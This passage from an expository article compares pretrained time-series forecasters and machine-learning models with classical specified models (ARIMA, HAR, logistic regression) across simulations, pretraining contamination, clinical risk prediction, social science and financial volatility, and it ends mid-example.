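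For each combination, Ebrahim and colleagues divided every method's MASE by that of the most accurate method, which therefore has a ratio of 1.

| Method | Median ratio | Worst ratio | Worst ratio without the seasonal series of 24 values |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-3 | 1.01 | 1.31 | 1.31 |
| Automatic ARIMA | 1.03 | 2.22 | 1.62 |
| Average of the three | 1.11 | 3.00 | 2.08 |
| Automatic exponential smoothing | 1.19 | 3.50 | 2.72 |
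| Seasonal naive | 1.20 | 5.65 | 5.65 |
| Theta | 1.25 | 4.69 | 4.69 |

TimesFM-3 was not clearly more accurate than ARIMA in general. It did significantly better in 11 combinations and significantly worse in 9, and the design could not detect differences much below 6%. The large difference was in the worst case, which the researchers chose as a summary measure after freezing the protocol.

ARIMA's clearest wins came on the seasonal ARIMA process. With 48 or more values (at least four yearly cycles), its error was 21–24% lower than TimesFM-3's. Even the seasonal naive forecast beat TimesFM-3 on this process at every length. Theta's MASE rose as the series grew, from 1.94 with 48 values to 4.16 with 200. Theta is misspecified for this process because it estimates one fixed seasonal pattern from the whole history, while the actual pattern keeps changing. As the history gets longer, the older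 years pull the estimate further from the current pattern.

### A correct form and an estimable form

The most surprising failure was that of automatic exponential smoothing on data from the exponential smoothing process, since the family of models it chooses from includes the exact equation behind the data. With 24 values, its MASE was 3.03, which is 2.7 times the 1.14 for repeating last year, a method that requires no estimation. TimesFM-3 had a MASE of 1.15.

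Overfitting was not the cause. The program did not choose a seasonal equation for any of the 200 series, and its selection score shows why. The score, called AICc, adds a penalty of

2k + 2k(k + 1)/(n − k − 1)

for k estimated numbers and n observations, and the lowest score wins. Exponential smoothing with a trend and monthly seasons has 17 numbers to estimate: three smoothing weights, a starting level and slope, 11 starting seasonal values and the noise variance. With 24 observations its penalty is 136, while simple exponential smoothing has k = 3 and a penalty of about 7. The fit enters the score as n times the logarithm of the mean squared error, so the seasonal equation would need a squared error over 200 times smaller to win. With 200 observations the penalties are about 37 and 6, and a squared error 14% smaller is enough.

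A form is *correct* if some setting of its parameters matches the process, and *estimable* if the available data are enough to find a good setting. The seasonal form was correct but practically impossible to estimate from two yearly cycles. A second package made the same mistake, with a MASE of 3.30, so the software was not the cause.

Automatic methods have to choose a model's form as well as estimate its parameters. To separate the two tasks, Ebrahim and colleagues ran an "oracle" ARIMA that was given the true number of past values, differences and past errors and estimated only the coefficients. It beat TimesFM-3 in 15 of the 16 combinations with a pure ARIMA process. On non-seasonal ARIMA series of 24 values, automatic ARIMA's error was 10–14% higher than the oracle's because it had to search for the form. A forecaster who knows the true form can therefore still beat a model trained on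 a trillion values, even with a short series. On seasonal ARIMA series of 24 values, however, most of the oracle's fits failed to converge.

### How far the worst-case result extends

The 2.22 for automatic ARIMA comes from the seasonal ARIMA series of 24 values, where the best method was to repeat last year's values, which requires knowing that the season lasts 12 periods. In a later version with randomly drawn parameters, the researchers made the classical methods test for seasonality first. The test could not run on 24 values, so the naive method repeated last month's value instead, and its MASE rose from 1.09 to 4.26. ARIMA's error stayed at 2.30, but the lowest error was now 1.45, from TimesFM-3. ARIMA's worst ratio fell to 1.58, about the same as the 1.55 of TimesFM-3. Most analysts know whether their data are monthly, and with two years of monthly data they can repeat last year's values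 without any model.

Other pretrained forecasters had larger worst ratios. The ratio was 2.18 for the previous TimesFM, 2.24 for TiRex (a recurrent network with only 35 million parameters), and 2.75 and 3.06 for two models from Amazon's Chronos family. It is therefore hard to attribute the small worst ratio to pretraining alone.

Although the generated series were new, pretraining may have included series of the same kinds. According to *Pretrained Time-Series Foundation Models for Financial Return Forecasting* (2026), Google's developers trained an earlier TimesFM partly on series simulated from ARMA models, which are ARIMA models without differencing. TimesFM-3's training data also include synthetic series. Ebrahim and colleagues could not measure how much pretraining on similar series helped.

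On intermittent demand, TimesFM-3 had a MASE 22–27% lower than the best general-purpose classical method, but forecasting zero in every period gave an even lower MASE. MASE uses absolute errors, which can favour forecasts of zero when demand is intermittent, a weakness the M5 organisers had avoided. A shop that ordered stock using these forecasts would keep running out. When the researchers used the mean of the nine quantiles as the forecast instead of the median, TimesFM-3 was about as accurate as the historical average.

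### Prediction intervals and longer horizons

TimesFM-3's 80% intervals contained 80–83% of outcomes at every length, averaged over the nine processes. But their *coverage* (the share of outcomes inside the interval) ranged from 58% to 92% across individual combinations of process and length. It differed from 80% by an average of 4.7 percentage points, compared with 6.6 for ARIMA. The difference was clearest for the series whose level jumps once. The classical methods treated the jump as noise and produced intervals so wide that they covered at least 97% of outcomes. TimesFM-3's intervals were about half as wide and covered 83–89%.

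These results are all for forecasts 12 steps ahead. The researchers also generated series with 48 further values and ran three pretrained models on them. Over steps 25 to 48, excluding logistic growth, the worst ratio was 1.80 for TimesFM-3 and 1.41 for ARIMA. Coverage of their 80% intervals also fell, to 76% for TimesFM-3 and 72% for ARIMA.

The pretrained models failed more strangely on logistic growth, where they forecast a decline that did not happen. The series with 200 values had levelled off near 200 before the forecasts began, and the actual values stayed there. By the 48th step, the average forecast had fallen to 128 for TimesFM-3, 98 for the previous TimesFM and 146 for Chronos-2. TimesFM-3's MASE over the 48 steps was 8.37, compared with 1.11 for repeating the last value and 2.51 for ARIMA. Ebrahim and colleagues could not establish the cause. If a Holt equation predicted such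 a decline, an analyst could check its slope, but TimesFM-3's 330 million parameters have no individual meaning, and outsiders cannot inspect its whole training corpus.

### Real series, short and recent

The simulated series are only a rough guide to real ones. For each of 1,000 monthly series from the M4 competition, Ebrahim and colleagues found the most similar simulated series and used them to predict whether TimesFM-3 or ARIMA would do better. The predictions had a correlation of 0.06 with the actual results, so the matching did not help choose a method for a particular series.

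On M4's official 18-month test, TimesFM-3 did about as well as the entries ranked fifth to seventh in 2018. Four entries, including Smyl's winning hybrid, narrowly beat every pretrained model. The researchers then shortened each history to its most recent months, and the table gives the MASE of several methods on these shortened histories.

| Method | 24 months | 48 months | 96 months | Full history |
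|---|---|---|---|---|
| TiRex | 1.027 | 0.956 | 0.949 | 0.916 |
| TimesFM-3 | 1.046 | 0.961 | 0.942 | 0.929 |
| Average of Theta, smoothing and ARIMA | 1.096 | 0.955 | 0.947 | 0.929 |
| Automatic ARIMA | 1.175 | 1.019 | 0.979 | 0.939 |
| Repeating last year | 1.306 | 1.306 | 1.306 | 1.306 |

TimesFM-3's lead over ARIMA shrinks from 11% with two years of data to 1% with the full history, which is usually over 20 years. As in the simulation, two yearly cycles were too few for the automatic methods. TimesFM-3's lead over the average of three specified models was under 5% even with two years of data, and the researchers did not test whether it was statistically significant. Unlike in the simulation, repeating last year's values did badly on these short histories, because real series have trends.

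The original Chronos was trained on the monthly M4 series, without the final 18 months. A test designed to rule out such exposure for TimesFM-3 used 101 monthly US economic series and forecast January 2025 to June 2026 from the previous 20 years. TimesFM-3's documented real-world training data end in 2023. ARIMA had the lowest mean MASE at 0.540, followed by TiRex and the average of the three classical methods at 0.556, with TimesFM-3 at 0.607. Statistical tests found no significant difference between TimesFM-3 and the classical methods. A few series raised TimesFM-3's mean error because it extended a recent movement too far, such as the interest rate cuts of 2024.

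All 101 series cover the same 18 months of the same economy, so they are weaker evidence than 101 independent series would be. Still, the result does not support the claim that TimesFM-3 has made ARIMA obsolete for long economic series.

Some users may care more about speed and licensing. On an ordinary processor, automatic ARIMA took about 2.4 seconds per series and TimesFM-3 about 0.05. Google's licence for the TimesFM-3 weights forbids commercial use, although the previous version has no such restriction.

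### How much pretraining contamination matters

Most tests of pretrained forecasters use public data, as do most training corpora, so the two can overlap. *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2025) traced the data behind 22 published models. Of the 401 datasets it identified, only about 24 (6%) had not been used to train any of the models. Two models were trained on an Australian electricity dataset that served as supposedly unseen test data for two others. Overlaps can be hard to find because people rename, rescale and regroup datasets. For example, another electricity dataset was a subset of the Australian one with every value divided by 1,000.

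Meyer and colleagues call this direct leakage and distinguish it from indirect leakage, in which the training data contain a related series from the test period. Removing the test series from the corpus does not prevent indirect leakage. A model trained on the German stock index through the crash of early 2020 has learned the shape of that crash and could "forecast" it in the American index without any American training data.

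Yang, Sehgal and Bayati (2026), in *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?*, used daily rainfall from US gauges to measure how much leakage improves scores. They checked day by day that 299 stretches of data from 2010–2014 were in the released training files of Chronos, and compared them with 300 stretches from neighbouring gauges, over the same years, that were not in the files. For each stretch, Chronos received 512 days of history and had to forecast 64 days. If training on a gauge's own record had helped much, Chronos should have done better on the first group.

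The pretrained forecaster did slightly worse on rain gauges in its training corpus than on neighbouring gauges. For one of the four model sizes, its cross-entropy, which is high when the model gave a low probability to what happened, was 5.03 higher on the gauges in the corpus, with a 95% interval from −5.65 to 16.05. Cross-entropy on the neighbouring gauges averaged 134.65, so the largest advantage on the corpus gauges compatible with the data was 5.65/134.65, or 4.2%. After adjusting for the corpus gauges having rainfall that was harder to forecast, Yang and colleagues put the upper limit on this advantage at 4.8–5.2% across the four sizes, and at up to 5.7% when they allowed for neighbouring gauges recording the same storms.

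A second experiment helps explain the small effect. The researchers added copies of particular stretches to a training corpus, continued training, and counted how many repetitions each model needed to forecast those stretches measurably better. Five of the six models needed between 8 and 80, and the sixth showed no measurable improvement even after 320. In its original training, Chronos would have received each day of a rain record only about once.

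This result covers one family of models and one kind of data. Three days in four were dry, and rainfall 64 days ahead is mostly unpredictable, so there was little pattern to memorise. Neighbouring gauges recorded much of the same weather, so the limit applies to a gauge's own record, not to indirect leakage through its neighbours. Yang and colleagues mention an earlier experiment by Meyer's group in which adding related series from the test period changed a small model's error by about 12% on average.

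Detection is not a reliable alternative to measurement. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) notes that an unusually low error may only mean that a series is smooth. On the rain gauges, four such scores did no better than guessing, although they recognised the planted copies.

Testing on data recorded after a model's release removes direct leakage, but the new scores can't be compared with old ones. Chronos forecast rainfall from June 2024 onwards more easily than earlier rainfall from the same network, and the difference between periods was about twice the difference between the two groups of gauges. Comparing only the old and new scores would therefore have mostly measured the change in weather. Comparing several models over the same new period avoids this problem.

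*Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used that approach on 120 series of Google searches. The errors of two older language models rose by 12% and 15% after June 2024, when their training data ended. The errors of two pretrained forecasters, whose documented training data covered neither period, rose by less than 2%. The later period was therefore probably not much harder to forecast, and the language models had probably benefited from information about the earlier period in their training data.

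### Leaderboards

Jain and Sen report that TimesFM-3 ranks first among pretrained models on the public benchmarks GIFT-Eval, fev-bench and TIME. The lead changes often, and earlier in 2026 IBM Research announced that its models led several categories of GIFT-Eval. Three weeks after TimesFM-3 appeared, Meyer, Sole and colleagues (2026) reported in *t0* that their new model ranked third on both GIFT-Eval and fev-bench. On GIFT-Eval, the model's error for the whole predicted distribution was about 53% lower than the seasonal naive forecast's and within 4% of the best pretrained model's.

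The leading models perform far better than a naive forecast but are close to each other. The 4% gap is about the size of the advantage that Yang and colleagues could not rule out, although the two studies used different measures. Different test data could easily change the ranking of models this close together. Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues cite a study in which 46% of the models could be made to look best by choosing the right four test datasets.

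Newer benchmarks try to avoid data that the models may have seen in training. Qiao, Pan and colleagues (2026) built TIME from 50 datasets that earlier benchmarks had rarely or never used. This protects against direct leakage only until developers add those datasets to a training corpus. Wen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) go further in *LiveHouse-TS* by collecting each forecast before the outcome exists. Their 17 continuously updated datasets include river flow, air quality and bicycle hire. The ranking of models on these datasets differs considerably from the ranking on fixed benchmarks.

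### Two applied comparisons

Farm prices suit pretraining because a few hundred monthly values are too few to train a large network. *The Promise of Time-Series Foundation Models for Agricultural Forecasting* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) compared 17 methods on US prices for corn, soybeans, wheat and cotton. The five pretrained models took the first five places for monthly prices. Their advantage came from pretraining rather than from using a neural network, since the deep networks trained on the prices themselves all did worse than repeating the last price, which came sixth. The weak results of those networks agree with the 2018 study of short M3 series.

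Wang and Zhang also compared annual averages with forecasts from the US Department of Agriculture, which uses futures prices. The best pretrained model's error was lower than the department's by 55% for wheat, 19% for corn and 7% for soybeans, but the department did better on cotton. These figures somewhat overstate the pretrained models' advantage, because the researchers picked the best model for each crop after seeing the results and had only a few years to compare. The department's wheat forecast was also easy to beat, since 14 of the 17 methods did so. Most of the prices date from before the models' release, so the models may have been trained on them.

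Nicolaysen (2026), in *Zero-shot time-series foundation models against the Khepri v1.5 baselines*, designed a test to address that problem. The models forecast carbon emissions per unit of electricity in nine Norwegian and Swedish zones for each hour of a four-day period. Before running any pretrained model, Nicolaysen registered the analysis and the smallest difference it could reliably detect. Across forecasts starting on 361 days in 2025, three pretrained models had average errors 0.95 to 1.35 percentage points lower than those of seasonal ARIMA and gradient-boosted trees. All three had lower errors than ARIMA in every zone.

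The comparison was slightly uneven. Both baselines kept parameters learned from data through 2023, and ARIMA received only the latest 45 days before each forecast. The pretrained models received the latest 8,192 hours (over 11 months). Part of their advantage may therefore come from longer and more recent input, and refitting a baseline every month could have narrowed the gap.

Nicolaysen tested the models on data from after 15 October 2026, when the newest of them came out, so that none could have been trained on it. The pretrained models' errors were again lower, by 0.73 to 1.33 points. But only 14 starting days were available, too few to reliably detect differences smaller than about 3 points. Nicolaysen reported the result as "not determined" and set up a program to make new forecasts every day.

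## Matched comparisons in medicine, social science and economics

A matched comparison gives a specified model and a learned model the same records, outcome and test cases, whereas the models in Nicolaysen's test worked from different amounts of history. Researchers have published hundreds of matched comparisons, but many are less well matched than they look.

### Clinical risk models

The best-known review of matched comparisons in medicine is *A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning* (Christodoulou and colleagues, 2019). It covers 282 comparisons from 71 studies that predicted a yes-or-no outcome, such as death or a complication, with both logistic regression and at least one machine learning method. The two kinds of model had the same average AUC in the 145 comparisons that the reviewers rated at low risk of bias, while machine learning had a higher average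 AUC in the 137 at high risk.

The reviewers measured the differences on the scale ln(AUC/(1 − AUC)). Machine learning's advantage in the high-risk comparisons was 0.34, which would raise an AUC of 0.75 to 0.81. In the low-risk comparisons the average difference was zero, with a 95% interval from −0.18 to 0.18. If logistic regression has an AUC of 0.75, this interval corresponds to an AUC of about 0.71 to 0.78 for machine learning, so the review does not rule out a small average gain. The median study had only eight events per predictor, far fewer than most learned models needed in the experiments of van der Ploeg and colleagues, so the review is mainly evidence about small clinical datasets.

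Bias can enter through the test. Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, count 48 of the 71 studies as affected by leakage or related errors. Bias can also enter through unequal treatment of the two models. *Application of machine learning for lung cancer survival prognostication* checked 12 studies for differences in how each side selected variables, handled continuous measurements and dealt with rare outcomes, among other things. Three gave the machine learning models and the logistic regressions different predictors, so their results cannot separate the effect of model form from the effect of the predictors.

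More recent reviews have not produced a consistent winner either. The table gives average AUCs from three of them, with 95% intervals where available.

| Outcome | Regression | Learned models |
|---|---|---|
| Five-year survival with breast cancer | 0.79 (0.70–0.85) | Boosted trees 0.84 (0.78–0.89), random forests 0.82 (0.76–0.87) |
| Poor recovery from stroke although doctors reopened the artery | 0.83 | 0.81 |
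| Leak after surgery for stomach cancer | 0.78 (0.72–0.82) | 0.85 (0.75–0.91) |

The breast cancer figures come from *Evaluating the Performance of Machine Learning Models*, where results for the same method varied widely between studies. *Systematic evaluation of predictive models for futile recanalization before thrombectomy*, the stroke review, found AUCs from 0.78 to 0.87 for individual regressions and from 0.65 to 0.98 for learned models. The reviewers suspect small samples and overfitting. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of risk prediction models for anastomotic leak*, the surgical review, included only models that researchers had tested on outside patients. That is a demanding test, but only two of the six studies used machine learning, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.09).

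Two other reviews differ on how logistic regression compares with machine learning. *Using artificial intelligence to predict mortality in AKI patients*, on deaths from any cause among people with acute kidney injury, found a higher pooled AUC for logistic regression than for boosted trees, random forests or neural networks, but the difference was not significant. *The Efficacy of Electronic Health Record-Based Artificial Intelligence Models for Early Detection*, on pancreatic cancer, ranked logistic regression between two machine learning methods, below neural networks and above random forests.

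Most of these averages are not matched comparisons, even when the individual studies are. If the studies that used boosting had patients whose outcomes were easier to predict, boosting would get a higher average AUC without being the better method. *Machine learning to predict adverse perinatal outcomes* avoids this by pairing the best machine learning model with the best logistic regression from the same study. But a study may have tried five learned models and only one regression. If the five were equally good and their test scores varied independently with a standard deviation of 0.02, the best of them would score about 0.023 above their average by luck. The scores of models tested on the same patients tend to rise and fall together, so the real effect is probably smaller.

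### A weak logistic regression

A specified model can also lose a comparison because the analyst chose its form badly. The title of one review, *Poor handling of continuous predictors in clinical prediction models using logistic regression*, names a common mistake. Suppose that 300 patients have body temperatures of 35, 37 or 39 °C, with 100 patients at each, and that 20, 5 and 20 of them die. A logistic regression with a straight-line term for temperature estimates a slope of zero, so it gives every patient a 15% risk and has an AUC of 0.5. A tree with two cuts separates the middle group from the other two and has an AUC of 0.63.

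Adding the square of temperature to the regression gives the same 0.63 with one more parameter. The gain of 0.13 therefore came from allowing a curve, although a paper could report it as a gain from machine learning. A clinician who knows that both fever and hypothermia are dangerous could have specified the curve in advance. A learned form would have had a real advantage if nobody had known to look for the curve.

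*Beyond Comparing Machine Learning and Logistic Regression in Clinical Prediction Modelling* argues that no method is best for all tabular clinical datasets and that improving data quality would help more than using a more complex model. This agrees with the theory, because errors in the recorded outcome add noise, which raises the sample size a flexible model needs to outperform a simpler one. The paper accepts that machine learning is clearly superior for images and free text. Nobody can write down a useful equation from pixels or words to a diagnosis.

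### The Fragile Families Challenge

Social scientists have also tried giving learned models many more predictors. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020), by Matthew Salganik and colleagues, describes a competition that used the Fragile Families study, which had followed American children from birth. The organisers gave 160 teams data on 4,242 families, with 12,942 variables collected up to the age of nine. Teams had to predict six outcomes at age 15: the child's school grades and persistence, the household's material hardship and eviction, and whether the main carer had lost a job or taken part in job training. Teams saw the outcomes for half of the families, and the organisers scored the entries on withheld outcomes.

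The score was

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) ÷ (sum of squared errors from always predicting the training mean)

so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than the mean. The best entries scored about 0.2 for material hardship and school grades and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. An R² of 0.2 means a typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) of √0.8, or 0.89, times that of predicting the mean for everyone. Thousands of variables and 160 teams had therefore lowered the typical error by 11% at best, and by about 2.5% for the four harder outcomes.

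The best entries were only slightly more accurate than a regression with four predictors. Three described the mother at the child's birth (her education, marital status, and race or ethnicity), and the fourth was an earlier measurement of the outcome or something close to it. Different methods also produced similar forecasts. For each outcome, even the two most dissimilar entries had forecasts that were closer to each other than the best entry's were to the truth.

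This result leaves open whether learned forms have much to offer in social science. The teams had about 2,100 families with known outcomes and six times as many variables, so a weak interaction between two variables would have been very hard to find. Important causes may also be missing from the survey, or may occur after the age of nine. In the error formula, the part that no team could remove was large, but the challenge does not show how much of it more families or better questions would remove.

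### Civil war and the filled-in test data

Errors have undermined reports that complex machine learning models predict civil war better than logistic regression. In 2016 David Muchlinski and colleagues reported that a random forest predicted the outbreak of civil war far better than three well-known logistic regressions. Other papers then reported similar gains from forests and boosted trees. Kapoor and Narayanan searched this literature and found 12 papers that held out test data and shared complete code and data. Four of them claimed that complex machine learning models outperformed logistic regression, and those four were the only ones with errors that invalidated their results.

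In the study by Muchlinski and colleagues, the leak came from *imputation*, filling in missing values with estimates. Suppose a model uses only one input, the share of agricultural exports in a country's economy. In the training data, this share averages 30% before wars and 10% in peaceful years. The test data contain two wars and two peaceful years, and the export share is missing for all four. If the imputation program uses the test outcomes, it can fill in 30% for the two wars and 10% for the two peaceful years. A model that has learned to associate high shares with war then ranks both wars above both peaceful years, with an AUC of 1, even though the outcomes were the only information about these four cases. Without the outcomes, the program would fill in the same value for all four, and the AUC would be 0.5.

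The actual test data were close to this extreme. More than 95% of the values were missing, and 70 of the 90 variables had no values at all. The researchers had imputed the training and test data together and had let the program use the outcome as one of its variables.

The leak helped the forest more than the regressions because the forest was better at finding a pattern that the imputation program had created. Imputed values for peaceful years clustered in a narrow range, while those for wars were spread out. If all peaceful years had a value of 10 and four wars had values of 4, 6, 20 and 30, a tree with cuts at 8 and 15 would separate them perfectly. A logistic regression with one coefficient can only make the risk rise or fall steadily with the input, so it would rank two wars above the peaceful years and two below, giving an AUC of 0.5.

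When Kapoor and Narayanan imputed the test data without using the test outcomes, the forest lost its lead:

| Model | Published AUC | AUC without the leak |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.94 | 0.64 |
| Logistic regression of Hegre and Sambanis | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| Logistic regression of Collier and Hoeffler | 0.90 | 0.57 |
| Logistic regression of Fearon and Laitin | 0.69 | 0.54 |

Kapoor and Narayanan also simulated the problem with 1,000 wars and 1,000 peaceful years. The single input was normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 1 for wars and 0 for peace. On complete data, no method could be expected to classify more than about 69% of cases correctly. With 95% of the values missing, a fair test should give about 51%, since a forecaster can only guess the cases with no data. But the forest's measured accuracy rose as they deleted more values and imputed them with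 the leaky procedure.

The corrected figures in the table are weak evidence about forests, because 95% of the values in the test set were missing. Kapoor and Narayanan do not endorse using that test set. Two of the other papers are more informative, because they reused the imputed training data, in which only about 17% of the values had been missing. In one, the best forest's score fell from 0.91 to 0.75, below a logistic regression at 0.79. In the other, the lead of the best learned model shrank from 0.14 to 0.01. The fourth paper had a different error, which was to include proxies for the outcome among its inputs.

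Small numbers of wars also make the models harder to compare. Nine of the 12 papers gave no significance test or measure of uncertainty for their comparisons. In one whose test data contained 11 outbreaks of war, the best model's reported AUC of 0.85 had a 95% interval from 0.66 to 0.95, which included the AUCs of most of the models it had reportedly outperformed.

Such errors also occur outside political science. Kapoor and Narayanan collected reviews from 17 fields that had found leakage or related problems in 329 papers. One study predicted high blood pressure using inputs that included drugs doctors prescribe for it. The 329 papers are not a random sample, so they cannot be used to estimate what share of published comparisons is wrong. But none of the four errors in the civil war papers could be detected by reading the papers, and Kapoor and Narayanan found them only because the data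 and code were public.

### Volatility in the stock market

Financial data offer much longer records than civil wars do. The *realized volatility* of a share or an index measures how much its price moved during a day: add up the squares of its returns over every five minutes, then take the square root. Banks use forecasts of it to decide how much risk to take. The usual specified model is HAR, the heterogeneous autoregressive model:

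forecast = a + b₁ × (today's volatility) + b₂ × (average of the last 5 days) + b₃ × (average of the last 22 days)

The heterogeneous autoregressive (HAR) model has four coefficients, which an analyst can fit by least squares. *HARd to Beat* (2024) describes it as a widely used benchmark that often outperforms more complex models.

*Linear and nonlinear econometric models against machine learning models* (Kilic, 2026) compares HAR and four other specified models with boosted trees and four neural networks. The US Federal Reserve published a revised version in September 2026. The study uses data on the S&P 500 share index from 1996 to 2025 and forecasts volatility one, five and 22 trading days ahead from 2006 onwards. One of the specified models, Markov-switching HAR, assumes that the market alternates between two hidden states with partly different coefficients, and weights its forecasts by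 the estimated probability of each state. Another is a version of ARIMA with *long memory*, in which the effect of a shock fades very slowly.

The table shows each model's mean squared error divided by HAR's, so a value below 1 means the model had a lower error than HAR. The models could use only past volatility, and Kilic refitted them every year on all the data up to that point.

| Model | 1 day ahead | 5 days ahead | 22 days ahead |
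|---|---|---|---|
| Markov-switching HAR | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Long-memory ARIMA | 1.12 | 0.62 | 0.42 |
| Standard neural network | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.06 |
| LSTM (a recurrent network) | 1.11 | 1.07 | 1.10 |
| Boosted trees (XGBoost) | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.12 |

No learned model was clearly better than the four-coefficient equation, and two other specified models had far lower errors. Results for 40 individual shares from 2015 to 2025 were similar. The best learned model sometimes had a lower error than HAR, but in the main analysis it did not beat the best specified model for any share at any horizon. Refitting every three months instead of every year did not change the ranking, and neither did adding economic indicators, news sentiment and measures of political risk as inputs.

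The long-memory result needs checking, however. The squared error of long-memory ARIMA, before division by HAR's error, was 0.104 at all three horizons, while HAR's rose from 0.093 at one day to 0.246 at 22 days. Volatility should be harder to forecast a month ahead than a day ahead. The error would stay constant if the program had used actual values up to the day before the target, and this leakage would favour a specified model. Kilic states that every forecast uses only information available on the day it is made, so there may be another explanation, but without one the lead of long-memory ARIMA at the longer horizons is hard to accept.

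*Linear and nonlinear econometric models against machine learning models* also changed its ranking of the specified models between versions. In the August 2025 abstract, the best models were two that switch coefficients when an observed variable crosses a threshold, either abruptly or gradually. In the revision, those two are about as accurate as plain HAR. I put more weight on the near tie between HAR and the learned models, which does not depend on these disputed results, than on the large leads of the other specified models.

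Part of those leads may also come from using more of the past. Long-memory ARIMA works from the whole series of past values, and Markov-switching HAR uses the whole series to estimate which state the market is in. The boosted trees and the standard network, by contrast, received the same three averages as HAR, so their comparison with HAR is well matched.

Learned models have done better on related problems. Options on the S&P 500 have many strike prices and expiry dates, and each option's price implies a volatility for the index. *Capturing Heterogeneity* (Kim and Oh, 2026) specifies a HAR-type equation for forecasting these volatilities and uses boosted trees to learn how to group the options by strike price and expiry, with separate coefficients for each group. This lowered the typical error one month ahead by 13% compared with using the same coefficients for all options.

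Pretrained forecasters have brought only a small gain. Alessio Brini compared nine pretrained models with eight specified ones on 50 shares, currencies and futures, in a study included in RePEc's *New Economics Papers on Forecasting* (2026), a digest of working papers. The pretrained models had lower errors overall, but mainly because of a few unusual assets. When each asset counted equally, only one of the nine, a small network called Tiny Time Mixers, beat a HAR model of the logarithm of volatility at every horizon, and only narrowly. A simple average of the two models' forecasts was among the statistically best methods for at least 98% of the assets.

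### Growth, inflation and financial stress

Macroeconomic data have many series but short histories. Sixty years of monthly data contain only 720 observations of each series, and few recessions. In these conditions, keeping the coefficients small may matter more than learning the model's form. In a paper listed by RePEc, Chi, Giannone and colleagues forecast the range of possible economic outcomes from a large set of predictors. They found that shrinking the coefficients, as ridge regression and the lasso do, was essential, while allowing nonlinear relations improved accuracy only slightly.

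Aldasoro and colleagues found a larger gain from learned models when they forecast stress in the markets for US government bonds, foreign exchange and short-term loans. Random forests had a pinball loss up to 27% lower than autoregressive benchmarks, which forecast a series from its own past, and the gain was greatest at horizons of up to 12 months. Expectations about the economy and uncertainty about monetary policy were among the most useful predictors. The benchmarks lacked this information, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from the forests' form.

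Comparisons of economic forecasts have a further problem, because statistical offices revise their figures. A model fitted to today's figure for growth in early 2008 uses information that no forecaster had in 2008. MACROCAST, a small pretrained forecaster, avoids this by using only the versions of the data available at each date. Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar trained it first on artificial series and then on series simulated from ARIMA and other specified models fitted to those early versions. On a standard set of US monthly series, it beat a forecast based on the latest value alone in about 80% of the combinations of series and horizon. It also outperformed two stronger benchmarks, both specified models of the kinds that had generated its training examples.

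Results for single countries are more mixed. In a study by Li and Feng, listed in an earlier RePEc digest, models with a simple neural network had the lowest average MASE for forecasts of economic output. Averaging several models also helped in most countries. A Greek study in the same digest found that simple autoregressions were hard to beat for measures of economic activity, even with a model that summarised many other series.

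The digest also describes an experiment that shows why real-time tests matter, in which Alam and colleagues asked ChatGPT to forecast US inflation. When they prompted it to forecast as if from a past date, its accuracy was comparable to existing benchmarks, but its forecasts of future inflation were mostly inaccurate and out of date. Its training data may have included the past figures, whatever date the prompt gave. The study dates from January 2026, so it is weak evidence about the accuracy of current models.

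### Where the learned form wins

Learned forms gain most when there are many cases and the outcome depends on curves or combinations of inputs that the specified equation leaves out. Examples are the clinical datasets on which Silvey and Liu's boosted trees beat logistic regression by at least 0.05 in AUC, and the options, whose volatility follows different patterns at different strike prices and expiry dates. A large number of predictors or a long record is not enough by itself. The Fragile Families teams had almost 13,000 variables but gained little because they had few families to learn from. Kilic had about 7,500 days of data, but three averages already captured most of what the learned models could find.

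Weak tuning can hide such an advantage or create a false one. *Methodological conduct of prognostic prediction models developed using machine learning in oncology* found that samples were often too small for the learned models, which makes these models look worse than they could be. Reviews of regression-based cancer models have found similar faults. For specified models, the subtitle of *HARd to Beat* suggests that researchers tend to overlook the choice of how much recent data to use when refitting HAR.

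These effects can be larger than the difference under study. In Kilic's one-day forecasts, the standard neural network ties with HAR but has a squared error 82% higher than Markov-switching HAR's. A paper that used only one of these specified models as its baseline would therefore reach a very different conclusion about machine learning depending on which it chose. Brini likewise found that choosing the right pretrained model mattered more than choosing between pretrained and specified models in general.

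## What can be inferred from a specified and from a learned model

In Kilic's one-day volatility forecasts, HAR and a standard neural network had the same average error, but an analyst can learn different things from them. HAR's coefficient b₁ is how much the forecast rises when today's volatility is one unit higher and the two longer averages stay the same. No single weight in the network can be interpreted this way.

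### What a coefficient claims

In the regression y = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + ε, the coefficient b₁ is the difference in the average outcome between cases that differ by one unit in x₁ and have the same x₂. Another sample would give a slightly different estimate, and the *standard error* is the typical size of that variation. With two inputs it is about

s / √(n × v × (1 − ρ²))

where s is the standard deviation of the noise, n the number of observations, v the variance of x₁ and ρ the correlation between the inputs. With s = 1, v = 1 and n = 100, the standard error is 0.10 if the inputs are uncorrelated and 0.23 if their correlation is 0.9. The 95% *confidence interval* reaches about two standard errors to either side of the estimate. An analyst who drew many samples and calculated an interval from each would find the true b₁ inside about 95% of them.

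This holds only if the form is right and the errors are independent with a constant spread. If the form is wrong, more data narrow the interval around the wrong value. Breiman recalled that William Cleveland, a pioneer of checking residuals for patterns, admitted in 1993 that the method could not reveal a poor fit in more than four or five dimensions.

The analyst must also have chosen the form without looking at the data used to estimate the coefficients. Suppose that 20 inputs have no relation to the outcome or to each other, and the analyst tries them all and keeps the one with the strongest link. The chance that at least one of the 20 has a 95% interval that excludes zero is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, but the usual formula does not account for the other 19 inputs tried. Choosing the inputs on one half of the data and estimating the coefficients on the other half avoids this problem.

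Even a correct interval for b₁ only describes a difference between existing cases. To interpret b₁ as the effect of changing x₁, the analyst needs further assumptions, mainly that the equation includes every common cause of x₁ and the outcome, and no variable that either of them affects.

### How a missing term reverses a sign

A kiosk charges more for ice cream in summer. Its records cover four months:

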